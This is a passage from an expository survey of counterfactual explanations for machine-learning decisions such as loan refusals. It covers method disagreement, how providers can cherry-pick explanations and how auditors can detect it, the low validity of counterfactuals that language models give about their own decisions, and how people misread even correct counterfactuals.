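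Ezzeddine and colleagues designed this method for models that are already fair. If the bank's model requires one group to save five times as much as another, more even-handed letters do not reduce what that group has to save. The bank could make the advice look equal only by telling the other group to save more than it needs to. The bank has to change the model to remove the difference.

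## Many valid counterfactuals and the provider's choice among them

Under the bank's original rule, the refused applicant would have got the loan with any combination of income and balance that scores at least 39. Her refusal therefore has an unlimited number of correct counterfactuals, and the bank sends her one of them.

Requiring the smallest change narrows the choice, but "smallest" depends on the feature scales, and two changes can be equally small. Suppose another lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both a permanent job and a savings account. An applicant with only the permanent job could get the loan by adding either a guarantor or a savings account. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) starts from an account by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, on which a counterfactual statement has to hold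 in all the closest possible worlds. A complete answer would then be "with a guarantor or a savings account". To give such an answer, a program has to find every counterfactual at the minimum distance, which takes a lot of computation and can be infeasible when features take infinitely many values.

### How far common methods disagree

In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured how much the explanation depends on the method. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 tabular datasets. They then explained 200 cases per model with ten counterfactual methods and two other methods, SHAP and Anchors, producing 192,000 explanations in total.

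For each case, they counted the features that a provider could avoid mentioning because at least one counterfactual left them unchanged. On average, these made up 99.6% of all features. They also counted the features that a provider could choose to mention because at least one counterfactual changed them, which made up 62% for the random forests and 63% for the neural networks.

The first figure is less surprising given that the method that changed the fewest features changed only about 15% of them, and so left out some 85%. The measure is also calculated for each feature separately. A provider that wanted to avoid sex, marital status and family relationship together would need a single counterfactual that changes none of the three. The share of features that a provider could choose to mention varied more, from about 20% to 100% depending on the dataset. The kind of model made almost no difference.

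Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, show the results of nine of these ten methods for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset with 14 features. One method, GeCo, found no counterfactual. The others gave these answers:

| Method | Features changed | Which features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DiCE | 1 | Other investments |
| SEDC | 1 | Bank account |
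| CBR | 2 | Bank account, residence time |
| NICE (sparsity) | 4 | Residence time, job status, employment time, savings |
| NICE (proximity) | 5 | Age, residence time, job status, employment time, savings |
| NICE (plausibility) | 7 | Age, residence time, home status, occupation, employment time, housing expense, savings |
| NICE (nearest real case) | 8 | Age, residence time, home status, occupation, job status, employment time, housing expense, savings |
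| WIT | 14 | All of them |

DiCE and SEDC each make a single change, but the changes are different. CBR's change to the residence time was unnecessary, since changing the bank account alone was enough. Only WIT changes the applicant's sex, but it also changes everything else, so its answer doesn't show whether sex mattered.

Both comparisons used methods from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for newer methods. The model gives the other output at each of these points, so the disagreement doesn't mean that any method made a mistake, as Brughmans and colleagues stress.

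### Properties that no method can combine

The disagreement would matter less if one method were best in every respect. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that this is impossible for nine formal properties. Their proof covers features with finitely many values. They list seven combinations that no method can achieve, and all seven include success, which means giving at least one answer in every case. A method that always answers cannot also:

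- use only values the person doesn't have, and guarantee that everyone with those values gets a different output
- use only values the person already has, and guarantee that the output changes however those values change
- give the same non-empty answers to everyone with the same output, and use only values the person has
- give the same non-empty answers to everyone with the same output, and use only values the person doesn't have
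- give non-empty answers made up only of values that everyone with that output shares.

The other two combinations conflict almost by definition. One of them requires a non-empty answer to contain only values the person has and also only values she lacks.

The first conflict in the list is the most relevant to a refused applicant. Suppose a lender approves people who have a car loan or a mortgage but not both, and refuses everyone else. It can truthfully tell an applicant with neither that she would have been approved with a car loan. But this isn't true of everyone with a car loan, because some also have a mortgage. "With a mortgage" fails for the same reason, and "with both" leads to a refusal. A method limited to answers of this kind that hold for everyone would give her no explanation.

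Proximity, sparsity and plausibility are not among the nine properties, so the theorem does not prove that they conflict. The evidence for a conflict comes from experiments such as the comparison of 14 methods by Furman and colleagues.

Amgoud and Cooper also prove that any method that always returns an answer, uses only new values and changes this person's output is equivalent to ranking all the candidates and returning the best. The usual distance-based methods are all of this kind and differ only in the ranking. The nine properties don't determine which ranking to use, so someone has to choose it.

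### When a choice becomes cherry-picking

Barocas and colleagues warn that the choice of which features to highlight gives decision makers unchecked power. Goethals and colleagues describe three motives for abusing this power: avoiding liability, promoting the provider's beliefs and making money. A hiring company could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that knowing the programming language Python would have got her an interview, and show her an advertisement for a Python course. It could also give applicants it doesn't want to hire true explanations that call for harder changes.

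*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists cherry-picking as one of seven causes of harm from explanations. In its example, a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for a smaller amount, but withholds the fact that being male would have been enough.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, turn this idea into a formal definition. Let F be the set of models that the provider considers, and A the set of explanation methods. Each random seed counts as a separate method, so that a method always gives the same answer to the same question. The admissible explanation space for a person x contains every explanation that some method in A gives for some model in F. A utility function u(x, e) scores each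 explanation e, for example by the number of features it leaves unchanged. The provider ranks the explanations by this score, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if

rank(e) > 1

or in other words, if the provider issues it although another one ranks higher.

In their example, a lender refuses an application from a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The admissible space contains five counterfactuals. The distance in the table is Euclidean, with income and age rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a change of gender or employment counting as 1.

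| Counterfactual | Income | Gender | Employment | Age | Features changed | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| C | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| D | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the lender's rule is to change as few features as possible, A ranks first. A lender that issues C instead, to avoid mentioning gender, is cherry-picking. The applicant learns that she would have been approved with a permanent job, €1,000 more and one more year of age, and has no reason to suspect that gender affected the decision.

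But C ranks first by distance, which is also a reasonable criterion, so whether C is cherry-picked depends on which ranking the lender actually used. Someone who sees only C and a sensible-looking rule can't tell whether the lender chose the rule before or after seeing the candidates. Hinns and colleagues call it "omittance" when a provider leaves part of the real procedure out of what it discloses.

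The definition doesn't require the ranking to be a good one. A lender whose published rules forbid any change to gender isn't cherry-picking when it issues B or C, although the applicant learns just as little about gender as if it were. The definition also covers an honest lender whose software returns a lower-ranked answer by mistake.

### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues tested how well an outside auditor could detect this kind of selection. They used a random forest that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from census data in the Adult dataset. They generated counterfactuals with a version of DiCE that swaps in random values from the training data. The simulated provider withheld those that changed sex, marital status or family relationship.

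An auditor with full access has the code, the model, the seeds and the stated ranking, and can recompute every candidate. In one test, the provider ran DiCE with ten seeds for each person and said it had chosen the closest result. The auditor recomputed the explanations for ten people and found that some of the provider's choices were not the closest.

In a second test, the provider said it had chosen the counterfactual that changed the fewest features. The auditor checked the same ten people and found no discrepancy. Many candidates change the same number of features, so the provider could usually find one that changed as few as possible and didn't change a sensitive feature. For eight of the first 100 people, however, the issued explanation changed more features than necessary. At that rate, a random sample of ten people would include no such case 43% of the time, and an auditor would need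 to sample 36 people for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Even with full access, an auditor can examine only the procedure that the provider discloses. The auditor can confirm that this procedure produces the issued explanations, but not that the provider never tried another procedure and discarded the results.

**With partial access**, the auditor lacks something, such as the seeds or the model itself, and can't recompute the exact candidates. The auditor might instead look for signs of selection in the quality of the explanations, since a provider that avoids certain features would presumably issue slightly worse counterfactuals. To test this, the researchers ran DiCE 100 times with all features open to change and 100 times with the sensitive ones locked, varying the seeds of the model and of the search. Each run covered the same 500 people. When the researchers paired the runs by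 seed, the locked run changed fewer features on average than the open one in 25 of the 100 pairs.

Locking features can improve the result because this version of DiCE first tries changing one feature, then two, then more, and stops at the first success. With fewer features to draw from, it wastes fewer attempts on changes that don't matter. Changing the seeds also moved the averages at least as much as locking features did. The search seed had a larger effect than the model seed, and switching to another version of DiCE had a larger effect than either. Proximity and plausibility varied in much the same way. An auditor who sees one set of averages can't tell whether they come from selection or from an ordinary run with a different seed.

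These experiments show that quality scores are a poor way to detect whether a provider has selected among counterfactuals, but an auditor who can run a similar search could also count how often sensitive features appear. If ordinary runs changed sex in 5% of explanations, there would be only a 0.6% chance that none of 100 explanations changed it. Such a batch would be good evidence that the provider excludes the feature, but not that it intends to deceive anyone. Many providers reasonably hold sex and age fixed because people cannot act on advice to change them.

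An auditor who has only the explanations, perhaps because several recipients have pooled their letters, can conclude almost nothing. Hinns and colleagues prove that if the provider could have used any model and any method, every explanation is possible and no set of letters can show that one was cherry-picked. In practice, computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of possible explanations is finite but enormous. An auditor would have to check them all to rule out cherry-picking, although finding a single better one would prove it.

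An auditor can learn more from pooled letters if the provider has said what kind of model it uses. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear model, but tells one refused applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan and another that a lower income would have. In a linear model, income always counts in the same direction, so the claim and the letters cannot all be true. The auditor has then found a false statement about the model or the method, but not necessarily the explanation that the lender withheld.

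### Fixing the specification in advance

Since selection is so hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend leaving less room for it beforehand:

- Developers of explanation methods should let users control every random seed and should remove hidden sources of randomness.
- Providers should make their explanations exactly reproducible and disclose the full explanation specification. This includes the computing budget, stated as a number of steps rather than as time, because a faster computer gets further in a minute.
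- Auditors should rerun the declared procedure and test how much the results change with other seeds and settings.
- Regulators should agree on specifications for each field, such as banking, that cover the ranking, the permitted changes, the kinds of model and the method.

Where a method needs randomness, they want a policy to determine the seeds, for instance a set that the provider declares in advance.

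A seed policy can limit the provider's choice among counterfactuals. The lender from earlier approves loan terms of up to 24 months or at least 48. For an applicant who asked for 39 months, 58% of random starts led to advice to shorten the loan to 24 months, and the rest led to advice to extend it to 48. If the lender may run the search ten times and pick a result, it will have both answers to choose from in more than 99% of cases. If a published rule instead derives each applicant's seed from her application number, the lender has only one answer per applicant. It could try several rules before publishing one, but it would gain little, because about 580 of every 1,000 such applicants would be told 24 months under any of them.

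Some choices, however, push every explanation in one direction. A lender can test different feature scales, distances or lists of locked features on past applicants, see which produce the letters most convenient for it, and declare those settings. The effect doesn't average out across applicants, and an auditor who reruns the declared procedure will find nothing wrong. A standard set by someone other than the lender is a better safeguard. Goethals and colleagues argue that governments should agree on such standards, give the people affected a say in them, and require independent audits. The problem can return when the model is retrained, since a lender free to choose among several equally accurate models can compare their explanations first.

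Auditing usually requires access that providers are reluctant to give. *ExpProof* (2025) proposes a cryptographic way around this. The provider publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that ties it to one model and one set of explanation parameters. With each explanation, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that lets the customer verify that the provider ran the agreed algorithm on the committed model, without revealing the model's weights. Applied to counterfactuals, this would prevent a lender from swapping models or settings between applicants, but it would not improve a badly chosen algorithm. A bank that committed to the model with the stray pocket of approvals could still prove that it had correctly computed the advice to save $500.

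### The case for giving several counterfactuals

The provider's choice of explanation matters most when the provider and the person receiving it have opposing interests. Goethals and colleagues contrast this with cooperative settings, such as data scientists debugging their own company's model, where having several explanations to choose from is useful. Having several can also help a loan applicant, but only if she is shown more than one.

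Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that several different counterfactuals may often be more helpful than the closest one. The bank doesn't know whether its applicant could more easily save $10,000 or find a better-paid job, but she probably does. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reviews methods that produce such sets and gives the same reason for offering them, which is that the provider usually can't observe what the user needs. Definitions of diversity vary, and some sets are more useful than others. For example, three counterfactuals with balances of $14,000, $14,100 and $14,200 give the applicant practically the same option.

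*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) provides some indirect support for offering several varied counterfactuals. About 200 people rated counterfactual explanations, and feasibility and trust were the best predictors of how satisfied they were. Since different people can do different things, a varied set is more likely to contain something feasible. But the study didn't test whether people do better with several explanations, and people can be satisfied with advice that later fails.

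Offering a set of counterfactuals doesn't prevent cherry-picking, because the bank could offer three and still leave out the one that involves gender. Showing every counterfactual would prevent that, but Brughmans and colleagues point out that this could overwhelm the applicant and reveal the model. Two counterfactuals are enough to reveal the bank's original rule to anyone who knows that it is linear. The straight line through an income of 50 with a balance of 14 and an income of 70 with a balance of 4 is the bank's exact approval boundary. A competitor could copy it, and the applicant could use it to work out that an income of 60 with a balance of 9 would also be enough. Martens and colleagues add that explanations can expose personal data, because an attacker may be able to combine them with other information to identify people and learn private facts about them.

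A deployer could also separate advice from evidence of discrimination by holding sex fixed when it searches for advice, and then telling everyone whether the output would have been different if only their recorded sex had been different. The second step takes one query to the model and leaves the provider nothing to select. It would reveal direct use of sex, but not discrimination through related features such as occupation.

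A provider can also summarise many counterfactuals in one statement. Ignatiev and colleagues propose explanations that name the features to change and the features to keep, and guarantee the new output whatever happens to the rest. The applicant with only a permanent job would learn that a guarantor is enough whatever else changes, and that a savings account is enough as long as she keeps her job. If she received only the nearest point, she would not know that her job matters in the second case but not the first. In experiments with tree ensembles and neural networks, these explanations generally required no more feature changes than popular methods that return a single point. There can still be several such statements for one refusal, so the provider still needs a rule for choosing which to send.

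## Counterfactuals that language models give about themselves

Suppose the bank replaces its rule with a large language model that reads each application as text. The model refuses the applicant with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000. A loan officer then asks, in the same conversation, what would have changed the decision, and the model writes that it would have approved her with a balance of $9,000.

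The model has written a plausible answer to the officer's question, but nobody has run it on an application with $9,000, so nothing guarantees that it would approve one. A search program runs the model on many changed inputs and normally returns one for which the output changed. To the applicant, both kinds of explanation look the same.

The officer can check the claim by opening a new conversation, pasting in the application with the balance changed to $9,000, and asking for a decision. Researchers call this resubmitting the input in a fresh context. The old conversation is unsuitable because a language model's output depends on all the preceding text, which now includes the claim that $9,000 is enough. If the applicant reapplies, her application will arrive without that text. A language model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Researchers usually turn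 off this randomness for the test, but if the bank's system leaves it on, the officer should resubmit the application several times.

### Valid or close, but rarely both

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured whether such counterfactuals are valid and how much further they go than necessary. The second measurement requires the nearest input that would change the model's answer, which is impractical to find among all possible texts. The researchers therefore built three small datasets that contain every combination of a few features:

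- age and education, from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 (1,920 combinations)
- area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, from which it predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 combinations)
- age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, from which it predicts heart disease (1,936 combinations).

They turned each combination into a short text and collected the model's prediction for all of them, which gave them its complete decision boundary. The predictions don't have to be correct, since a counterfactual only has to change the model's own answer.

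They used Gower's distance, which expresses the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and averages the fractions. The excess distance of a counterfactual x′ is then

d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x* is the closest input to x for which the model really gives the other answer. Take a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and suppose the nearest change that would take it above $1.5 million is an area of 5,000 square feet. Areas in the dataset run from 500 to 10,000, so this change has a distance of (2,000 / 9,500) / 4, or about 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64 and the excess distance is 0.59.

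The researchers tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. In one request, they asked the model for changed data that would have led it to the other answer. In a separate request, they asked for the smallest such change, explained Gower's distance, and told the model to place the changed data just across its own decision boundary. The table shows averages over the seven models.

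| Dataset | Any change: valid | Any change: excess distance | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: excess distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could change the input by any amount, nearly all their counterfactuals were valid, but most went far past the decision boundary. When o3 had to make a house more expensive, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That answer is true, but readers learn almost nothing from it about what the model's decision depends on.

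When asked for the smallest change, the models gave mostly invalid counterfactuals. The share that were valid ranged from 10% to 67%, with the highest for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the income data. The small excess distances in the last column overstate the models' performance, because they cover only the valid counterfactuals, and a tiny change is most likely to work when the original input is already close to the boundary. The models found the exact nearest counterfactual in 3% of cases with the first request and 15% with the second, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

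For a refused applicant, a false counterfactual is worse than one that asks for a much larger change than necessary. If she is wrongly told that a balance of $9,000 would be enough, she may save that much and be refused again, wasting her effort. She would have seen that the advice was useless if the target had been $500,000.

With Llama 3.3, the trade-off remained under three other distance measures and 20 different wordings of each request. Turning on random sampling made little difference for any of the models.

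### Why the models miss their own boundary

Mayne and colleagues tested several possible causes of the invalid counterfactuals. One was that a model's boundary might move with the wording of the question, in which case no counterfactual could be reliably valid. They reworded the income question in 50 ways and found that Llama 3.3's predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and that 91% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under all 50 wordings.

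Difficulty comparing distances may also have held back the four models without extended reasoning, but it probably doesn't explain why the two DeepSeek models and o3 failed. When asked which of four alternatives was closest to a given house by Gower's distance, the first four models scored between 58% and 72%, where guessing would score 25%. The DeepSeek models scored about 99% or higher and o3 scored 100%, but all three still failed to produce counterfactuals that were both valid and close.

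The most likely remaining cause is that the models do not accurately predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that the larger DeepSeek model wrote before answering and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer for the changed house. The model discussed what makes houses expensive in general, or treated the boundary as belonging to some other model.

Prompting the model to predict its own answers hardly helped. The prompt told it to propose a change, imagine receiving the changed house in a new conversation, predict its answer, adjust the proposal and repeat this for at least five candidates. Validity on the house data rose only from 21% to 23%, and the excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. The model followed the steps but often mispredicted its own answers. The researchers note that standard training never rewards a model for predicting its answers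 in a separate conversation, and leave open whether different training would fix this.

### Better results from larger models

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, and whether a statement follows from a short text. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to try to change its own answer, and then classified the edited version in a fresh context. The table shows how often the answer changed with the basic prompt.

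| Model | Film reviews | Does the statement follow? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across all their settings, each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in this flip rate, but the gains shrank at larger sizes. On film reviews, Llama's rate rose 77 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters and only about 2 between 8 and 70 billion. This may be why Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. Their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, so they tested only sizes at which the gains had mostly levelled off.

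The tasks probably account for much of the difference in flip rates, which model size doesn't explain. Counterfactuals from Llama 3.1 70B changed the model's own answer in 82% to 96% of cases in the text tasks, depending on the task and prompt. Those from Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the same size, did so in only 10% to 25% of cases on the three tables when the model was asked for the smallest change. Almost any reader would agree that replacing "dull" with "brilliant" makes a review positive, so a model can succeed using general knowledge of language. To give the number of square feet that would take its own valuation of a particular house past $1.5 million, the model has to locate its own decision boundary.

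The two studies also use different definitions of a small change. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, which doesn't show how far a change goes past the boundary. Replacing "dull" with either "decent" or "brilliant" changes one word, but "brilliant" probably goes much further. They prompted the model for minimal changes too, but did not tell it to land just across its own boundary.

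In the same experiments, a prompt could also make a counterfactual look better without making it more accurate. In one version, the model first listed the words that had caused its answer and then changed only those. This gave the edits that best matched the passages human annotators had marked as evidence in 15 of 20 settings, and it kept the text closest to the original in 15 settings. But it did not consistently raise the flip rate. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the flip rate fell from 94% to 83%. Asking for the edit in the same conversation as the original answer gave the highest flip rate in 12 of the 20 settings.

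### A harder test with medical questions

Models do much worse when they have to reach one specific foil among several. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing dataset. For each question, the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a particular wrong option correct, then answer the changed question. The models succeeded in 25% of the 900 attempts.

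One question was about the dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a 50 kg patient. The model succeeded by raising the weight to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units, as required. In a typical failure, another model changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman and then gave the same answer as before. Changes that didn't alter the answer made up 57% of the failures. In another 26%, the model changed more of the case than necessary.

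A model could answer medical questions well and still do poorly at this task. One of the DeepSeek models answered 82% of the original questions correctly but succeeded with only 10% of its counterfactuals. MedGemma 27B, a model specialised in medicine, answered 87% correctly and succeeded with 63% of its counterfactuals.

Part of the low success rate comes from the study's design. The researchers always used the first option that differed from the model's answer as the foil, and sometimes no small change to the case may make that option correct. Language models also judged whether the changes were plausible, and no clinician checked them.

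### Using a search to correct the model

Resubmitting a counterfactual to the model takes only one query, so a deployer could reject any that fails to change the answer as claimed. The deployer could also use the model's counterfactual as the starting point in a search for a closer one. An unrestricted counterfactual is usually valid but changes more than necessary, so a program could move it back towards the original input in steps, resubmit it each time, and keep the last version before the answer reverts. The result would be valid and closer to the original input, though not necessarily the closest possible.

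Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether two records, such as two product listings, describe the same thing, and to give counterfactuals for their decisions. They then resubmitted the counterfactuals to check whether the decisions changed. Claude's counterfactuals were valid most often, and worked examples in the prompt helped all three models. But different prompts often produced different counterfactuals for the same decision, and validity fell sharply when each record had 105 fields.

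Search methods designed for this task gave more reliable explanations, but they need many queries, and each query to a large language model takes time and money. The researchers' own method, Ellmer, first asks the model in three different ways which features mattered, then searches only among those it names most often. Its explanations were about as good as those from a full search, and in the best case they cost about a tenth as much.

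All the models in these resubmission tests, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Deployers should still run the check on their own model rather than assume that newer models no longer have the problem, because the gains from size level off on the easy tasks and the harder tasks show no clear trend.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

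A self-explanation can be useful even if it doesn't locate the boundary. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested ordinary written explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A model answers a question about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
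2. The researchers choose a similar case from real data that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model predicts how the first will answer the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

They score the explanations by

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

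If the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 30% of the prediction errors (0.09 / 0.30), so the score is 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. As with flip rates, small models did worst, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

This is consistent with the failures on the house data. To help with prediction, an explanation only has to indicate which features matter and in which direction, not how large a change would be enough. The changed cases also come from the data rather than from the model.

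Much of the benefit also doesn't depend on self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The replacements removed 28% to 33% of the errors, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack, but it adds only 2 to 4 percentage points.

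Some explanations were seriously misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 let the car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle implied that it would let the car continue.

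Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found similarly mixed accuracy in models' reports about their own choices. They had GPT-5-mini and other small models choose between two options, such as drugs rated on efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. In 61% of cases, the named attribute matched the one inferred from the model's other choices. The inference was imperfect because the statistical model used to make it predicted about 80% of the choices.

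### When one language model rewrites the text for another

A language model can also write counterfactuals to explain a different model. Suppose a company wants to know how much an applicant's gender affects the ratings a program gives to CVs. It can ask a language model to rewrite a woman's CV as if the applicant were a man, run both versions through the program, and compare the ratings. The program itself produces both ratings, so the result is valid for those two texts, but the rewritten CV may not be the right comparison.

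*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this. The researchers define an artificial world in which, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which in turn affect the quality of a CV. GPT-4o writes a CV from the resulting values and a fixed persona and template. To make a reference counterfactual, the researchers change the gender, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the CV again with the same persona and template. They do the same for interviews with nurses about workplace violence and for descriptions of illness.

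They then asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite the original texts, and used the rewrites to estimate how much each change affected five other models, from small classifiers to GPT-4o. The estimates ranked the effects of two changes correctly only 49% of the time. Matching, which looks for similar existing texts that already have the desired value, was right 74% of the time in its best version and 64% in its worst.

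In an earlier benchmark, rewriting by language models did better than matching. People wrote that benchmark's reference counterfactuals by editing restaurant reviews, and Toker and colleagues think the language models did better because they edit much as people do, changing the relevant words and leaving the rest. If a change in gender also affects education, an edit that changes only the words about gender leaves out that part of the effect.

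The comparison favours matching in one respect, because matching takes its examples from the same artificial world as the reference texts, while Gemini had to guess how that world works. A different prompt might have helped Gemini. In a smaller test on the CVs, telling it to keep everything else fixed gave the right order 58% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompt in the main experiment. A company that only wants to know whether its program reacts to the word "woman" can still use the simple edit, since that question requires everything else to stay the same.

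## What people wrongly infer from correct counterfactuals

A counterfactual can be valid, plausible and stable and still give its reader false beliefs about the model. Suppose the bank uses its original rule and tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with a balance of $14,000. She concludes that her low balance was the main reason for the refusal. But compared with the bank's average approved borrower, her income, which the bank didn't mention, mattered three times as much as her balance. That borrower has an income of $74,000 and a balance of $8,000, and so scores 0.5 × 74 + 8 = 45, while the applicant scores 29. Of the 16-point difference, 12 points come from her lower income and 4 from her lower balance.

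She might also think that a feature she has to increase must have counted against her. Another applicant has the same income as she does and a balance of $10,000. He scores 35, so the bank advises him to add $4,000. Yet his balance is higher than the average approved borrower's and puts him 2 points ahead on that feature, so his income alone explains why he fell short.

### Reading importance into the smallest change

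Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people to find out how they reason when an explanation doesn't contain what they want to know. All nine had applied for a credit card before, and none had formal training in machine learning. The researchers trained a small neural network on six features from the HELOC data and presented it as a system that scores requests for a higher credit limit. It approves requests that score at least 50 out of 100. An applicant called Alex had scored 31, and the participants saw three explanations of his score, one at a time:

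- a counterfactual, found with Growing Spheres
- a feature-importance chart, which shows how much each feature raised or lowered this particular score
- feature-effect curves, which show how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, they answered four questions using only the information shown to them. Which three features most affected Alex's score? Did his current value for a certain feature count for or against him? Would a higher value raise or lower his score? What could he change to reach 50?

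A counterfactual answers only the last of these questions, and all nine participants read it correctly for that. They understood that Alex would have to make the suggested changes together. But seven also assumed that the features in the smallest change mattered most to his score. Four inferred from the direction of a suggested change whether the current value had raised or lowered the score. One of the four reasoned that a feature that had to increase "must have contributed negatively to the result before". Only this participant also assumed that changing a feature further would keep moving the score in the same direction, which is false of any model with a stray pocket of approvals.

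The participants rarely concluded that the information was missing. They filled the gap with assumptions about how the explanation worked that seemed reasonable to them. Xuan and colleagues call an explanation "leaky" when reading it correctly depends on details it leaves out. In the loan example, the missing detail is the pair of feature scales. With a different pair, the bank would have named income instead.

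Nine interviews are too few to show how common a mistake is, though they can show how people arrive at it. An earlier experiment with 200 people in the United Kingdom gives a better idea of how common it is. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed participants four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a disease. One was a counterfactual in which the model would have predicted a low risk if a person's glucose had been 150 and their body mass index 29, with a note that this was the smallest possible change. Participants then judged statements as true, false or impossible to infer.

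One statement was that body mass index and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors. Only 39% of participants recognised that they could not infer this from the counterfactual. The researchers used simple, transparent models and checked that every explanation was faithful, so inaccurate explanations can't account for the mistakes.

Many people also misread the counterfactual itself. Only 53% correctly judged a statement about its content, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. In one version, they had to recognize that lowering the body mass index alone would not have been enough. This follows from the note, because if one change had been enough, the two together would not have been the smallest change. The nine interviewees did better on this point, perhaps because they saw a chart instead of a sentence and had two minutes to study it.

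Even more participants drew an unsupported conclusion from each of the other three formats, though it wasn't always about importance. With feature-importance charts, the conclusion was that raising certain features would raise the predicted risk. Yet participants understood these charts (68%) and pictures of the decision boundary (85%) more often than they understood counterfactuals. A deployer therefore can't assume that an easily understood explanation is safe.

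### Why adding explanations does not repair the mistake

In the next stage of the interviews, the participants saw all three explanations of Alex's score on one dashboard. Together the explanations answered all four questions, but seeing them did not reliably correct the participants' earlier answers. Participants tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use the others to confirm it. One had concluded from a feature-effect curve that Alex's number of loans counted in his favour, and saw further support for this when the counterfactual left that number unchanged. But the smallest change that alters a result can leave out a feature that counted heavily against the applicant, as income did in the loan example.

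The participants then chose one explanation and asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot answered by showing other explanations suited to their questions. One participant who had chosen the counterfactual kept treating its features as the important ones even after reading a feature-importance chart. The chatbot had provided the right information but had not pointed out that the counterfactual could not show which features were important.

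Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that compares each question with a description of what the current explanation can show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says why and offers one that can. They tested the chatbot online with 316 people, but only on feature-importance charts and feature-effect curves, so it is unknown how well it would work for counterfactuals.

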